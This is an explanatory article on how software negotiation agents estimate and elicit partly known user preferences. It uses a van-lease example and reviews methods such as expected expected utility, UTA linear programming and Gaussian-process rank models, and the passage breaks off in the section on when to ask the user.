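# Software agents negotiating for users whose preferences are only partly known

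## What does an agent know, and not know, when it bargains for someone?

In automated negotiation, software makes and answers the offers. Each program, or agent, acts for a user, the person or organisation that has to live with the deal. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) reports that its use has grown in fields such as online commerce and power distribution in smart grids. Much of the appeal is that people often find haggling slow and stressful. But an agent can pursue only the preferences it has in a usable form, and most people have never put theirs into one.

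### A small negotiation

Suppose a bakery owner uses an agent to negotiate the lease of a delivery van. The agent has to negotiate the monthly rent (€400, €450 or €500), the length of the contract (6, 12 or 24 months) and insurance (included or not). Each of these is an issue, and its options are its values. A bid is a proposed deal with one value for every issue, such as €450 a month for 12 months with insurance. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible bids. The opponent is the leasing company or an agent acting for it.

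To compare bids the agent uses a utility function, a rule that gives each bid a number, here from 0 to 1, for how good it is for the user. The usual form is additive:

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is a bid, ωᵢ is the value it gives to issue i, eᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for that value, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. The weights add up to 1. Say the owner's weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for insurance. A rent of €400 scores 1, €450 scores 0.6 and €500 scores 0. A length of 6 months scores 1, 12 months scores 0.5 and 24 months scores 0. Having insurance scores 1 and not having it scores 0. A bid of €450, 12 months and insurance then has a utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65.

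If the talks fail, the bakery keeps its old van, which is worth 0.4 on the same scale. This utility of no deal is called the reservation value, and the agent should not accept an offer worth less.

The two sides also need rules for exchanging offers. Under the alternating-offers protocol, they take turns, and on its turn each side can accept the last bid, make a counter-offer or walk away. A deadline, say ten rounds, limits the exchange, and each side gets its reservation value if the rounds run out without a deal. The bakery's agent might open with €400, six months and insurance (utility 1). The company might reply with €500, 24 months and no insurance (utility 0). Some rounds later, the company proposes the bid with utility 0.65, and the agent has to weigh that against what it could still get by continuing. Some models penalise delay by multiplying the utility by δᵗ, where t runs from 0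 at the start to 1 at the deadline and δ is a discount factor of at most 1. With δ = 0.8, a deal with utility 0.65 drops to about 0.58 halfway through.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The agent in this exchange did not know which bids the company would accept. Unless somebody had supplied the weights and scores, it also did not know what any bid was worth to the bakery. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) use a separate model for each kind of uncertainty. The opponent model represents the agent's beliefs about what the other side will accept, and the user model represents its beliefs about the user's utility function.

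Errors in the agent's model of the owner are harder to detect than errors in its model of the company. If the agent overestimates the company's willingness to accept a bid, the company refuses and the agent learns of its mistake. If it overestimates how much the owner values a 24-month contract, the company may well accept. The negotiation then appears to have succeeded, and the error can't be detected from the record of offers. Baarslag and Gerding guard against this by letting their agent send or accept only bids whose utility the user has already confirmed, since otherwise it could not guarantee the reservation value.

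Most research has nevertheless dealt with the opponent. Researchers have built methods to estimate the probability that an opponent accepts a given bid, guess its deadline and forecast its next concession. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, observed that the vast majority of state-of-the-art agents assumed a fully specified user model. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* similarly reports considerable progress on making offers, accepting deals and modelling opponents, but continuing difficulty in representing the human user.

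An agent may lack knowledge of both what its opponent would accept and what its own user prefers. Opponents often hide what they would accept because the other side could exploit it, as Vente and colleagues note, so nobody building a negotiator can overlook that gap. The gap in knowledge about the user is easier to dismiss as a matter of data entry, because the user is on the agent's side and could in principle answer any question. Assuming a known utility function is also convenient for experimenters, who most commonly measure an agent's performance by the average utility of its deals and need a utility function to compute it. By 2020, handling incomplete knowledge of the user's preferences had become a competition task. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes that year's league, in which agents received a partial ranking of outcomes instead of the user's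 utility function.

Both uncertainties matter whenever the agent makes an offer, because the opponent may refuse it. If the opponent were sure to accept either of two bids, the agent would only need to know which one the user prefers, which is ordinal information. If the better bid has a one-in-three chance of being accepted and the other is nearly certain to be, the agent also needs to know how much better the better one is. That requires cardinal information, which assigns numerical values to the bids.

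### Why a full questionnaire fails

Asking the owner to rate every bid might work with 18 bids, but ten issues with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 bids. Rating one every ten seconds without a break would take a little over three years. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* points out that much of this work would also be wasted, since many of the bids may be so unattractive to the opponent that they never come up in the negotiation.

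Ten seconds is also optimistic. In the standard gamble, the classic way to measure a utility, the owner imagines a choice between getting a given bid for sure and a lottery that gives the best possible bid with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the owner no longer cares which to take, and that p is the utility of the bid. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports, from work on medical decisions, that people need training before they can answer such questions and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. The result also depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values of p.

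Additive utility makes the task much smaller. Ten issues with five values each need 50 scores and ten weights. If the best value of each issue scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the weights add up to 1, only 39 numbers remain free (30 scores and nine weights), instead of nearly ten million.

The saving depends partly on assuming preferential independence, which means that the value a user prefers for one issue doesn't depend on the rest of the bid. For example, a user who prefers a short contract when insurance is included must also prefer one when it isn't. Preferential independence is necessary for an additive function, but not sufficient. According to the slides of the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, an additive function exists if and only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the values of each issue considered separately.

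The van example shows what additivity requires. With the rent fixed, suppose the owner must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either 24 months with insurance or six months without it. The second gives either six months with insurance or 24 months without it. In both tosses, each contract length has a probability of one half, and so does insurance, so an owner with additive preferences must be indifferent between them. An owner who dreads two uninsured years would prefer the first toss, and no choice of weights and scores can represent that preference. Generalised additive models relax the condition by scoring small groups of issues together, here length and insurance as a pair, but they require eliciting more numbers.

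### Treating the utility function as uncertain

Even 39 numbers are more than most people have the patience to supply for one van, so the agent has to act on partial knowledge of the user's preferences. For a long time decision theory offered little help, because it took the utility function as given and applied probability only to events in the world. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, first published in 2000 with Daphne Koller as co-author, Chajewska (2013) argued that a person's utility for an outcome can also be a random variable. The paper's method learns a probability distribution over utility functions from a database of earlier interviews that had partly measured people's utilities. The distribution is a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), each representing a subpopulation with similar tastes. The method first treats a new user as a draw from that population, then narrows the distribution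 with each answer.

To act on such a distribution the agent takes an average of averages. For any one utility function, an offer has an expected utility, because the opponent may or may not accept. The agent then averages this over all the utility functions the user might have. Boutilier (2003) calls the result expected expected utility, or EEU. For one bid in the last round it is

EEU(ω) = α(ω) · E[u(ω)] + (1 − α(ω)) · r

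where α(ω) is the probability that the opponent accepts, r is the reservation value, and E[u(ω)] is the mean utility of the bid under the user model.

Suppose the bakery's agent knows the scores but not the weights. It assigns equal probability to two kinds of owner. One cares mostly about rent, with weights of 0.7 for rent, 0.1 for length and 0.2 for insurance. The other cares most about avoiding a long commitment, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. One round is left. Bid A is €450 for 12 months and bid B is €400 for 24 months, both with insurance.

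| Bid | Utility, rent-minded owner | Utility, commitment-averse owner | Mean utility | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

With a reservation value of 0.4 for both kinds of owner, EEU(A) = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.60 and EEU(B) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. The agent should send A, although B is better on average if the company accepts it.

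The calculation used only the two means from the user model. The same is true whenever an agent chooses a bid, provided the opponent's chance of accepting does not depend on the user's tastes. For each possible utility function, the value of an offer is a fixed multiple of u(ω) plus a constant, so its average depends only on the average of u(ω). The average weights in the example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as those of the owner at the start. An agent certain of those weights would therefore send the same bid as an agent unsure which of two very different owners it represents.

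Baarslag and Kaisers extend the formula to a planned sequence of bids. The agent multiplies the probability of ending up with each deal by that deal's mean utility and adds the products. The best bid to send first can depend on how many rounds remain. With one round left, A is the better bid, with an expected utility of 0.60 against 0.58 for B. With two rounds left, sending B first and A second gives 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.66, and the reverse order gives 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.636. They show that when there are two bids, the one with the higher mean utility should go first whatever the acceptance probabilities are, as long as a refusal does not change them.

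Decisions based on EEU, which averages over possible users, are sensitive to how the utility functions are scaled, a problem that Boutilier's 2003 paper examines. A utility function has no natural unit, so doubling every number in it, including the reservation value, still describes a person who makes all the same choices. But doubling the numbers for the rent-minded owner alone changes EEU(A) to 0.908 and EEU(B) to 0.93, so the agent now sends B even though nobody's preferences have changed. Setting the best bid to 1 and the worst to 0 for every possible owner only hides the problem, because it assumes that the step from worst to best matters equally to all of them. A common measure such as money can solve the problem where one exists. Otherwise the scale is a modelling decision that can change which bid the agent sends.

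### When the agent can ask

The spread of the user model starts to matter when the agent can ask the user a question. Suppose the agent can find out, before the last round, which kind of owner it has. If the owner is rent-minded, B is the better offer, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the owner is commitment-averse, A is better, at 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.584. The average is 0.642, against 0.60 without asking. The difference, 0.042, is the value of information, and the question is worth asking if the bother cost, the utility subtracted for troubling the user, is smaller than that. Now suppose both kinds of owner valued A at exactly 0.65 and B at exactly 0.70. The means would be the same and the agent would still send A, but the value of information would be zero because no answer could change the agent's choice.

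In an example from Baarslag and Gerding, a supplier has offered a user called Alice two software deals. The first has a utility between 0 and 1, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. If utilities are spread evenly over those ranges, both means are 0.5, so an agent that could not ask Alice would have no reason to prefer either deal. An agent that can ask should treat them differently, because the first might turn out to be worth 0.9, and the agent could then stop asking.

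Chajewska, Koller and Parr built this reasoning into a procedure in 2000. Their program starts from the distribution over the population and finds the best strategy for the mean utilities. It then estimates the expected loss from using that strategy, which is how much worse it is on average than the best strategy for the person's true utilities. If the loss is below a preset threshold, the program recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with the answer and repeats the process. Each question is a standard gamble with a fixed p, so the person only has to say which side is better, not find the exact point of indifference.

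The researchers tested the program on prenatal diagnosis, where a woman chooses between no test and two tests that differ in accuracy and in the risk of miscarriage. The model had 108 outcomes. Using the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, the researchers learned the distribution from four fifths of them and tested on the rest, in rotation. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015.

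These results are striking for a problem with 108 outcomes, and they support the central claim that a good decision needs far less than a full utility function. The averages hide some poor recommendations, though, with a loss as high as 0.28 under the looser threshold. The answers came from stored utility functions, so the simulated women never misunderstood a question or contradicted themselves, as the same authors say real people do. The approach also relies on a database of similar people. Medical centres collect such data, but a comparable source is harder to imagine for a bakery leasing a van.

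The procedure also values each question as if it were the last, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, set out to fix this. In Boutilier's example, a user likes exactly two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, and the system does not know which two. It can choose a gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. A liked outcome is worth about 0.95 and a disliked one about 0.05. One well-chosen question can at best narrow the possibilities to two overlapping pairs. The best gamble is then worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. No single answer would change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. A second question could have identified the pair and raised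 the result to about 0.95.

Boutilier's remedy was to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting in steps when the true state of affairs is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The system can put a question, which costs something and yields a possibly mistaken answer, or make a decision, which ends the process. If P is the system's current belief about the utility function, the value of being in that position is

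V(P) = max { best EEU of deciding now, best over questions q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(Pᵣ) ] }

where c(q) is the cost of question q, the sum runs over its possible answers r, Pᵣ is the belief after answer r, and γ is a discount factor. V appears on both sides, and this is how the value of later questions gets into the value of the present one.

The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier computed an approximate solution in advance. This took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes, but choosing each question then took only a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was rough, and although the program generally asked few questions, it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. Later work on negotiation has mostly kept the idea and looked for special cases that take less computation to solve.

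The closest thing to bargaining in Boutilier's experiments was an agent bidding for four goods in four simultaneous auctions, with a low, medium or high bid for each. To keep strategy out of the problem, Boutilier fixed the chance of winning at 0.2 for a low bid, 0.4 for a medium bid and 0.85 for a high bid. The bakery's agent must instead estimate how likely the leasing company is to accept each bid, and revise that estimate after every refusal, while still working out what the owner wants.

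## How can a ranking of a few bids be turned into utilities?

People find it hard to assign numbers to deals, so an agent may know only how its user ranks a few bids. Many different utilities can fit such a ranking, as a very small negotiation shows.

Suppose a buyer and a supplier negotiate two issues, price (low or high) and delivery (fast or slow). The buyer ranks all four bids from best to worst: (low, fast), (low, slow), (high, fast), (high, slow). If the buyer's utility is additive, with a score of 1 for the better value of each issue and 0 for the worse, the only unknown is the weight w of price. The four bids are worth 1, w, 1 − w and 0, in that order. Because the buyer prefers (low, slow) to (high, fast), w must exceed 0.5, but the ranking does not narrow it further. The bid (low, slow) may be worth 0.51 or 0.99, so if the buyer's reservation value is 0.6, the agent cannot tell whether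 to accept it.

The buyer could close this gap by including "no deal" in the ranking. If "no deal" ranks below (low, slow), that bid is acceptable. But the agent also has to decide which risks to take. Suppose the supplier has offered (low, slow), and the agent has one last chance to counter with (low, fast), which the supplier will accept with probability one half. Countering is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The agent should accept (low, slow) if it is worth more than 0.8 and counter if it is worth less, but the ranking is compatible with either value.

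Rankings become more informative when the issues have more values. If the price can also be medium, and the buyer prefers (medium, fast) to (low, slow), then the buyer must care more about getting fast delivery than about lowering the price from medium to low. Each comparison like this, between a change on one issue and a change on another, rules out some of the utility functions that the agent had considered possible. Many functions usually remain, and the methods below differ mainly in how they deal with that.

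### Ordinal regression

*Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos, 1982) introduced UTA, whose name comes from the French for "additive utilities". The method takes a person's overall judgements and finds a utility function that could have produced them. *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* (Siskos, 2018) explains an improved version, UTASTAR, step by step.

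The user first ranks a small reference set of options, with ties allowed. The options may be past decisions, a sample of those now available, or invented ones that are easy to judge. The method then gives each issue a function that starts at 0 for the worst value and never falls as the value improves. For a numerical issue such as price, the unknowns are the function's heights at a few points, which are joined by straight lines.

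Each pair of neighbours in the ranking becomes a constraint. The higher option's utility must exceed the lower one's by at least a small margin, and tied options must have equal utilities. There may be no utility function that fits the whole ranking, so the method adds error terms that can raise or lower each option's utility, and finds the function with the smallest total error. The constraints and the total error are linear in the unknowns, so linear programming can solve the problem.

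Often many utility functions achieve the same minimum error. UTASTAR then solves more linear programs, each making one issue's weight as large as the ranking allows, and averages the solutions.

Siskos illustrates this with a commuter who ranks five ways of getting to work by price, journey time and comfort. A suburban train comes first, two metro options tie for second, and a bus and a taxi follow. With a margin of 0.05, many functions reproduce this order exactly. The weight of price ranges from 0.05 to 0.94 across them and is 0.51 in the averaged function. The utility of the bus is 0.89 in the solution that gives price the most weight and 0.05 in the one that gives journey time the most, with an average of 0.47. The ranking barely constrains the bus's utility, but the final function alone does not show this.

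### A linear program solved by hand

The buyer's problem with three prices is small enough to solve on paper. Let a be the utility that a low price contributes, b the contribution of a medium price and c that of fast delivery. A high price and slow delivery contribute 0. Suppose the buyer ranks four of the six possible bids in the order (low, fast), (medium, fast), (low, slow), (high, fast). With a margin of 0.1, the program is to minimise z₁ + z₂ + z₃ subject to

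(a + c) − (b + c) + z₁ ≥ 0.1
(b + c) − a + z₂ ≥ 0.1
a − c + z₃ ≥ 0.1
a + c = 1

with no variable below 0. Each z is a slack term, the amount by which the solution falls short of satisfying one comparison. The last line sets the best bid to 1.

Setting all three slack terms to zero and replacing a by 1 − c turns the comparisons into b ≤ 0.9 − c, b ≥ 1.1 − 2c and c ≤ 0.45. The two conditions on b are compatible only if c is at least 0.2, so solutions exist for every c between 0.2 and 0.45. All of them are optimal because the total slack cannot be negative. They fill a triangle when b is plotted against c. Slow delivery and a high price add no utility, so each column in the table below is also the utility of a complete bid.

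| Solution | a, or (low, slow) | b, or (medium, slow) | c, or (high, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Corner 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Corner 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

With the same margin, the original ranking of four bids would have allowed any utility from 0.55 to 0.9 for (low, slow). The comparison involving the medium price lowers the upper limit to 0.8. An agent that uses the average will value the bid at 0.63 and accept it if the reservation value is 0.6, although the buyer's true utility may be 0.55.

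Averaging is reasonable in principle, because an agent choosing between offers needs only the mean utility of each. In a triangle, the average of the corners equals the mean of all the points inside, if the agent considers them equally likely. This no longer holds with dozens of unknowns, where the average of a few extreme solutions is only a convenient compromise.

*Ordinal regression revisited* describes a later variant, UTA-GMS, which avoids the choice by considering every function compatible with the comparisons. A preference is "sure" if it holds under all of these functions and "possible" if it holds under at least one. In the example, (low, slow) is surely better than (medium, slow), but either preference is possible between (medium, slow) and (high, fast).

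A negotiating agent could use the same idea by computing the lowest and highest utility that the constraints allow for the current bid. If the whole range is above the reservation value, the bid is acceptable whichever utility function is right. If the reservation value falls within the range, as with (low, slow) here, the agent has a reason to ask the user.

### Linear programming in a negotiation

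In 2018 Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, adapted this approach to negotiating agents. Their unknowns are the products pᵢ(v) = wᵢeᵢ(v), one for each value v of each issue i, since a weight multiplied by an unknown score would not be linear. The van lease has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of them. For every neighbouring pair in the ranking, with o the better bid and o′ the worse, the program contains the constraint

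Σᵢ [pᵢ(oᵢ) − pᵢ(o′ᵢ)] + z ≥ 0

and it minimises the sum of the slack terms z. Setting every unknown to zero would satisfy all of this, so the user must also name the best possible bid, which receives a utility of 1.

Even with that extra condition, the published program allows a function that makes every bid worth 1. This flat function meets all the constraints with no slack, because they require only that the better bid be worth at least as much as the other. UTA excludes it with its margin and by setting the worst value of each issue to 0. The reported accuracy shows that the solver did not return the flat function in the experiments.

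The experiments simulated a cooperative whose members trade electricity. In each period a member buys or sells up to 3 kWh, which gives seven possible values, and the members also negotiate over the type of energy. There were 147 possible bids with two periods and 7,203 with four. For each length of ranking, the researchers averaged 100 runs. They compared the estimated utilities of all the bids with the true ones using the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation and the largest error for any single bid. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree.

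The baseline is a simple points system. In a ranking of d bids, each issue value in the i-th bid gets d − i points. Each value's points are then added up across the bids and rescaled to between 0 and 1 to give its score. The scores don't reflect how much each issue matters.

In the larger domain, which has 7,203 possible bids, ranking about 50 of them (0.7%) brought the linear program's Spearman correlation close to 1. The smaller domain has 147 possible bids and needed a similar number ranked, about a third of the total. The linear program uses the ranking to determine the unknowns, and the larger domain has only 31 of these, compared with 17 in the smaller one, despite having 49 times as many possible bids.

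In this domain, however, an agent can reach a correlation of 0.7 from the scores alone, without a ranking. In one test, the agent knew the scores but had no comparisons and gave all five issues a weight of 0.2. Both correlations were still above 0.7.

To test whether the estimates were good enough for bargaining, the researchers had an agent concede over 180 rounds to an opponent that never accepted. They compared the agent's target utilities with those it would have chosen with full knowledge of the user's preferences. With 50 comparisons, the differences over the session totaled 0.120 for the linear program and 2.564 for the baseline, which was still off with 1,000 comparisons. Those totals are less than 0.001 and about 0.014 per round, so even the crude method's errors were small on average. The agent conceded at nearly the right pace, but the test did not measure what deals it would have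 reached, since no offer was ever accepted.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Tsimpoukis and colleagues note that with a total ranking only the Spearman correlation reaches exactly 1, because the order can be right while the utilities are wrong. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove how wrong the utilities can be when the order is right. They study the simpler problem in which the scores are known and only m weights are missing, and they distinguish two goals, predicting the user's answers to further comparisons from the same source and estimating the weights.

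If the user makes no mistakes, predicting their choices is easy, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to m/ε, where ε is the acceptable rate of wrong predictions. Estimating the weights can be impossible however many comparisons the agent receives. In the proof, every comparison is between two bids where one is better on every issue, such as a van at €400 for six months with insurance and one at €500 for 24 months without it. Every owner who likes low rent, short contracts and insurance gives the same answers, so an agent could predict them all perfectly and still learn nothing about the weights, such as how much rent matters relative to contract length.

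When the agent can compose the pairs itself, it can use a procedure from Ge and colleagues that cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half with each question. The number of questions needed grows only as m·log(√m/ε), where ε is now the acceptable error in the weights. The procedure requires the agent to be able to construct bids with any combination of scores. The buyer with two prices and two delivery speeds has already compared every possible pair, so more questions would not narrow the range of possible weights for price.

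When a user ranks bids all at once, what the agent learns depends on which bids were chosen for ranking. Beuthe and Scannella (2001) compared the main UTA variants on two sets of data and concluded that the options to be ranked need careful selection. They recommend a fractional factorial plan, a balanced subset of all the combinations that lets an analyst separate the effects of the issues with few examples. A random handful of bids may leave out some issue values, and the agent then learns nothing about those values from the ranking.

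### A Gaussian process over ranks

Linear programming produces one function, or at best a range, with no estimate of how likely each possibility is. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, by Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, represents the agent's beliefs about the user's preferences as a Gaussian process. Each bid x has an unknown preference level G(x), and the levels of any group of bids have a joint normal distribution. The distribution has a mean μ(x) for each bid and a covariance k(x, y) for each pair, which is high if the agent expects the user to feel similarly about x and y.

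The model allows for imprecise answers. If the user compares u and v, the probability of preferring v is

Φ( (G(v) − G(u) − τ) / s )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, τ is the difference below which the user regards two bids as tied, and s is the amount of noise in the answers. When the user does prefer v, the agent changes its mean for every bid x to

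μ(x) + B·[k(x, v) − k(x, u)]

where B is a positive number that is larger the less the agent expected the answer. A ranking of d bids supplies d − 1 such comparisons, which the agent can process one after another.

The simulation had ten options arranged in a line, like colours in a spectrum. Each option had a covariance of 0.5 with itself, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with options one, two and three places away, and zero with options farther away. If the user prefers option 6 to option 0, the mean for option 6 rises by 0.5B, those for options 5 and 7 by 0.3B, and those for options 4 and 8 by 0.2B, while the mean for option 1 falls by 0.3B. One answer therefore changes the agent's beliefs about options the user has never compared. In the linear program, the additive form has the same effect.

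To convert preference levels into utilities, the model defines the utility of a bid as the number of bids, itself included, that are no better than it. With ten bids, the worst has a utility of 1 and the best has a utility of 10. While the order is uncertain, a bid's expected utility is the sum of the probabilities that it is at least as good as each bid, itself included. Before any comparison, each of the ten bids has an expected utility of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Once the agent knows the complete order, every probability is 0 or 1.

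Leahu and colleagues consider this an advantage. They leave out beliefs about how much better one bid is than another because answers to comparisons can never confirm or refute them. But an agent that weighs a sure deal against a risky one has to use some magnitudes, and this model makes the steps between neighbouring ranks equal. For the buyer with four bids, the ranks rescale to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the second-ranked bid, (low, slow), is worth 0.67 however strongly the buyer prefers the first. If the supplier adds two terrible bids to the list of possible deals, the value of (low, slow) rises to 0.8, although the buyer's feelings about it haven't changed.

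In the test, the agent could ask for comparisons before each offer, but each question reduced its final utility by a set percentage. The researchers compared an agent that chose questions for their expected effect on its next offer with one that asked at random. With no penalty for questions, the selective agent obtained an average utility of 7.66 over 100 runs, and the random one 4.80 over 400 runs. An agent with the same one-step strategy and full knowledge of both sides would have obtained 8. Part of the gap between the selective and random agents arose because the first asked about ten questions and the second about four. The comparison is fairer with a 2% penalty per question, where both asked a little over four questions and the selective agent obtained 6.89 and the random one 4.22.

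These figures support the way the agent learned an order, but they can't measure how much worse the agent does by treating ranks as utilities, because the simulated user's true utilities were themselves ranks. The method is also untested on anything as large as the electricity domain. Computing the expected utilities requires a calculation for every pair of bids after each answer, or about 52 million pairs for 7,203 bids.

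### Searching for a function with a similar ranking

An agent can also guess whole utility functions and keep improving the guesses. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, do this for additive functions. Each candidate is a complete set of weights and scores. To grade it, the program ranks the user's listed bids by the candidate's utilities and computes the Spearman correlation with the user's own ranking,

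ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of ranked bids and d is the difference between a bid's positions in the two rankings. A candidate that swaps the middle two of the buyer's four bids has Σd² = 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The search uses the firefly algorithm, in which candidates move towards those with better grades, as fireflies move towards brighter ones. They also move partly at random so that they explore elsewhere. Bagga and colleagues used 20 candidates and 200 generations. This method can grade any function that puts bids in order, whether or not it is additive. But the grade depends only on that order. For the buyer with two prices, every weight between 0.5 and 1 gets a perfect grade of 1, so the search may stop at 0.55 or 0.95.

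The researchers tested the estimates in eight domains with between 48 and 15,625 bids and two user profiles in each. They ranked a random 5% or 10% of the bids and averaged the results of ten simulations. Ordinal accuracy was the proportion of bids in the correct order. Cardinal inaccuracy was the sum of the differences between the estimated and true ratings of the issue values.

| Averages over the 16 profiles | 5% of bids ranked | 10% of bids ranked |
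|---|---|---|
| Ordinal accuracy | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Cardinal inaccuracy | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Doubling the number of ranked bids improved the estimated order for all 16 profiles but made the estimated utilities less accurate for 13 of them. For one profile in the airport domain, ordinal accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.85, while cardinal inaccuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.78. More information shouldn't have this effect, since extra comparisons can only rule out utility functions. Some of it may be chance, because each figure comes from ten simulations, but the search also rewards only correct order, so nothing stops the magnitudes from drifting.

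Bagga and colleagues call the estimates quite accurate given the uncertainty, which is fair for the order of the bids but hard to defend for their utilities. The rankings were also fairly long, as 5% of the largest domain is 781 bids. If a ranking has no errors and the preferences are additive, a linear program with a small enough margin is guaranteed to find a function that reproduces the ranking, while the search may not find one. The agent's later results against competition agents don't establish how good its user model was, because the researchers had tuned its bidding tactics using the true utility functions of simulated users.

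### Mistakes and issues that interact

People make mistaken comparisons, but none of these experiments included one. In the van lease example, suppose the rent is fixed and the owner ranks the bids, from best to worst, as (24 months, insured), (6 months, insured), (6 months, uninsured), (24 months, uninsured). No additive function can fit this ranking, because the top two bids imply that 24 months is worth more than six, and the bottom two imply the reverse. With a margin of 0.1, the linear program needs a total slack of at least 0.2, which it can put entirely on either comparison or divide between them.

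Positive slack shows that the ranking and the additive form are incompatible. The user may have made a mistake in the ranking, or the ranking may be right because the user likes a long contract with insurance and dreads one without it. The agent has to ask the user to find out whether to give up the ranking or the additive form.

Tsimpoukis and colleagues regard this as a useful feature of their method, since non-zero slack could locate errors in the user's judgement. The general form of their published program cannot do this, because a flat function, which gives every bid the same utility, satisfies any ranking without slack. The minimum slack is therefore zero even for a contradictory ranking. The idea does work if the program requires a positive margin between ranked bids, or in their variant with known scores, where the function cannot be flat unless the scores are.

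Siskos describes two other ways to handle conflicting comparisons. One multiplies each slack term by the user's confidence in that judgement, so that the program violates doubtful comparisons first. The other minimises the number of violated comparisons instead of the total slack. A single gross error then counts as only one violation and distorts the rest of the function less, but the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair, which makes it harder to solve. In the Gaussian-process model, the noise term s prevents any one answer from being decisive, and contradictory answers partly cancel out.

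The harm done by a user's mistakes depends on which bids the user compares. In the usual statistical models, people err more often the closer two bids are in utility. Ge and colleagues prove that if the user keeps getting nearly equal pairs, the number of comparisons needed for reliable prediction can grow exponentially with 1/ε. The number stays manageable when the pairs are well spread out.

Mistakes can also be informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of noisy choice, the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. Choosing A over B 90% of the time implies a utility gap about 5.4 times as large as choosing A 60% of the time. The error rate therefore indicates how far apart two options are in utility, which an error-free ranking does not. To use this, an agent would need many independent answers to similar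 questions and a correct model of how its user makes mistakes, neither of which a single ranking provides.

A ranking can also show no sign of interactions between issues. Suppose the bakery owner's true utility for every outcome, including no deal, is the square of the additive figure. Squaring preserves the order, so an additive function fits a ranking of all 18 bids without any slack. The leasing company now offers €450 for 12 months with insurance, which has an additive utility of 0.65. The agent could instead make a final demand for the best bid, which has a 40% chance of success and otherwise leads to no deal. The demand is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 by the additive figures, so the agent accepts the offer. By the owner's true utilities, the offer is worth 0.42 and the demand 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.50, so the owner would have preferred the demand.

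## When is it worth asking the user what an offer is worth?

If the bakery agent had asked the user what the €450 offer was worth, it would have avoided its mistake by turning the offer down and making its final demand. But it can't ask about every bid, so it needs a way to tell which bids are worth asking about.

Baarslag and Gerding proposed a model of this decision in 2015. Their agent starts with a probability distribution for the utility of each bid. At any point in the negotiation, it can ask the user for the exact utility of one bid, at a bother cost, c, and it can ask about several bids in a row. These costs are subtracted from the final result whether or not there is a deal. The agent may send or accept only bids it has asked about.

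### The value of sending a bid

Suppose the agent knows that a bid has utility U, and believes that the opponent will accept it with probability p. The value of sending it is

v = p·U + (1 − p)·a

where a is the aspiration level, the utility the agent expects from carrying on if the opponent refuses. Calculating this exactly would mean working through every way the negotiation could continue. Baarslag and Gerding instead take a from a simple schedule that depends on the round and usually falls towards the reservation value as the deadline approaches.

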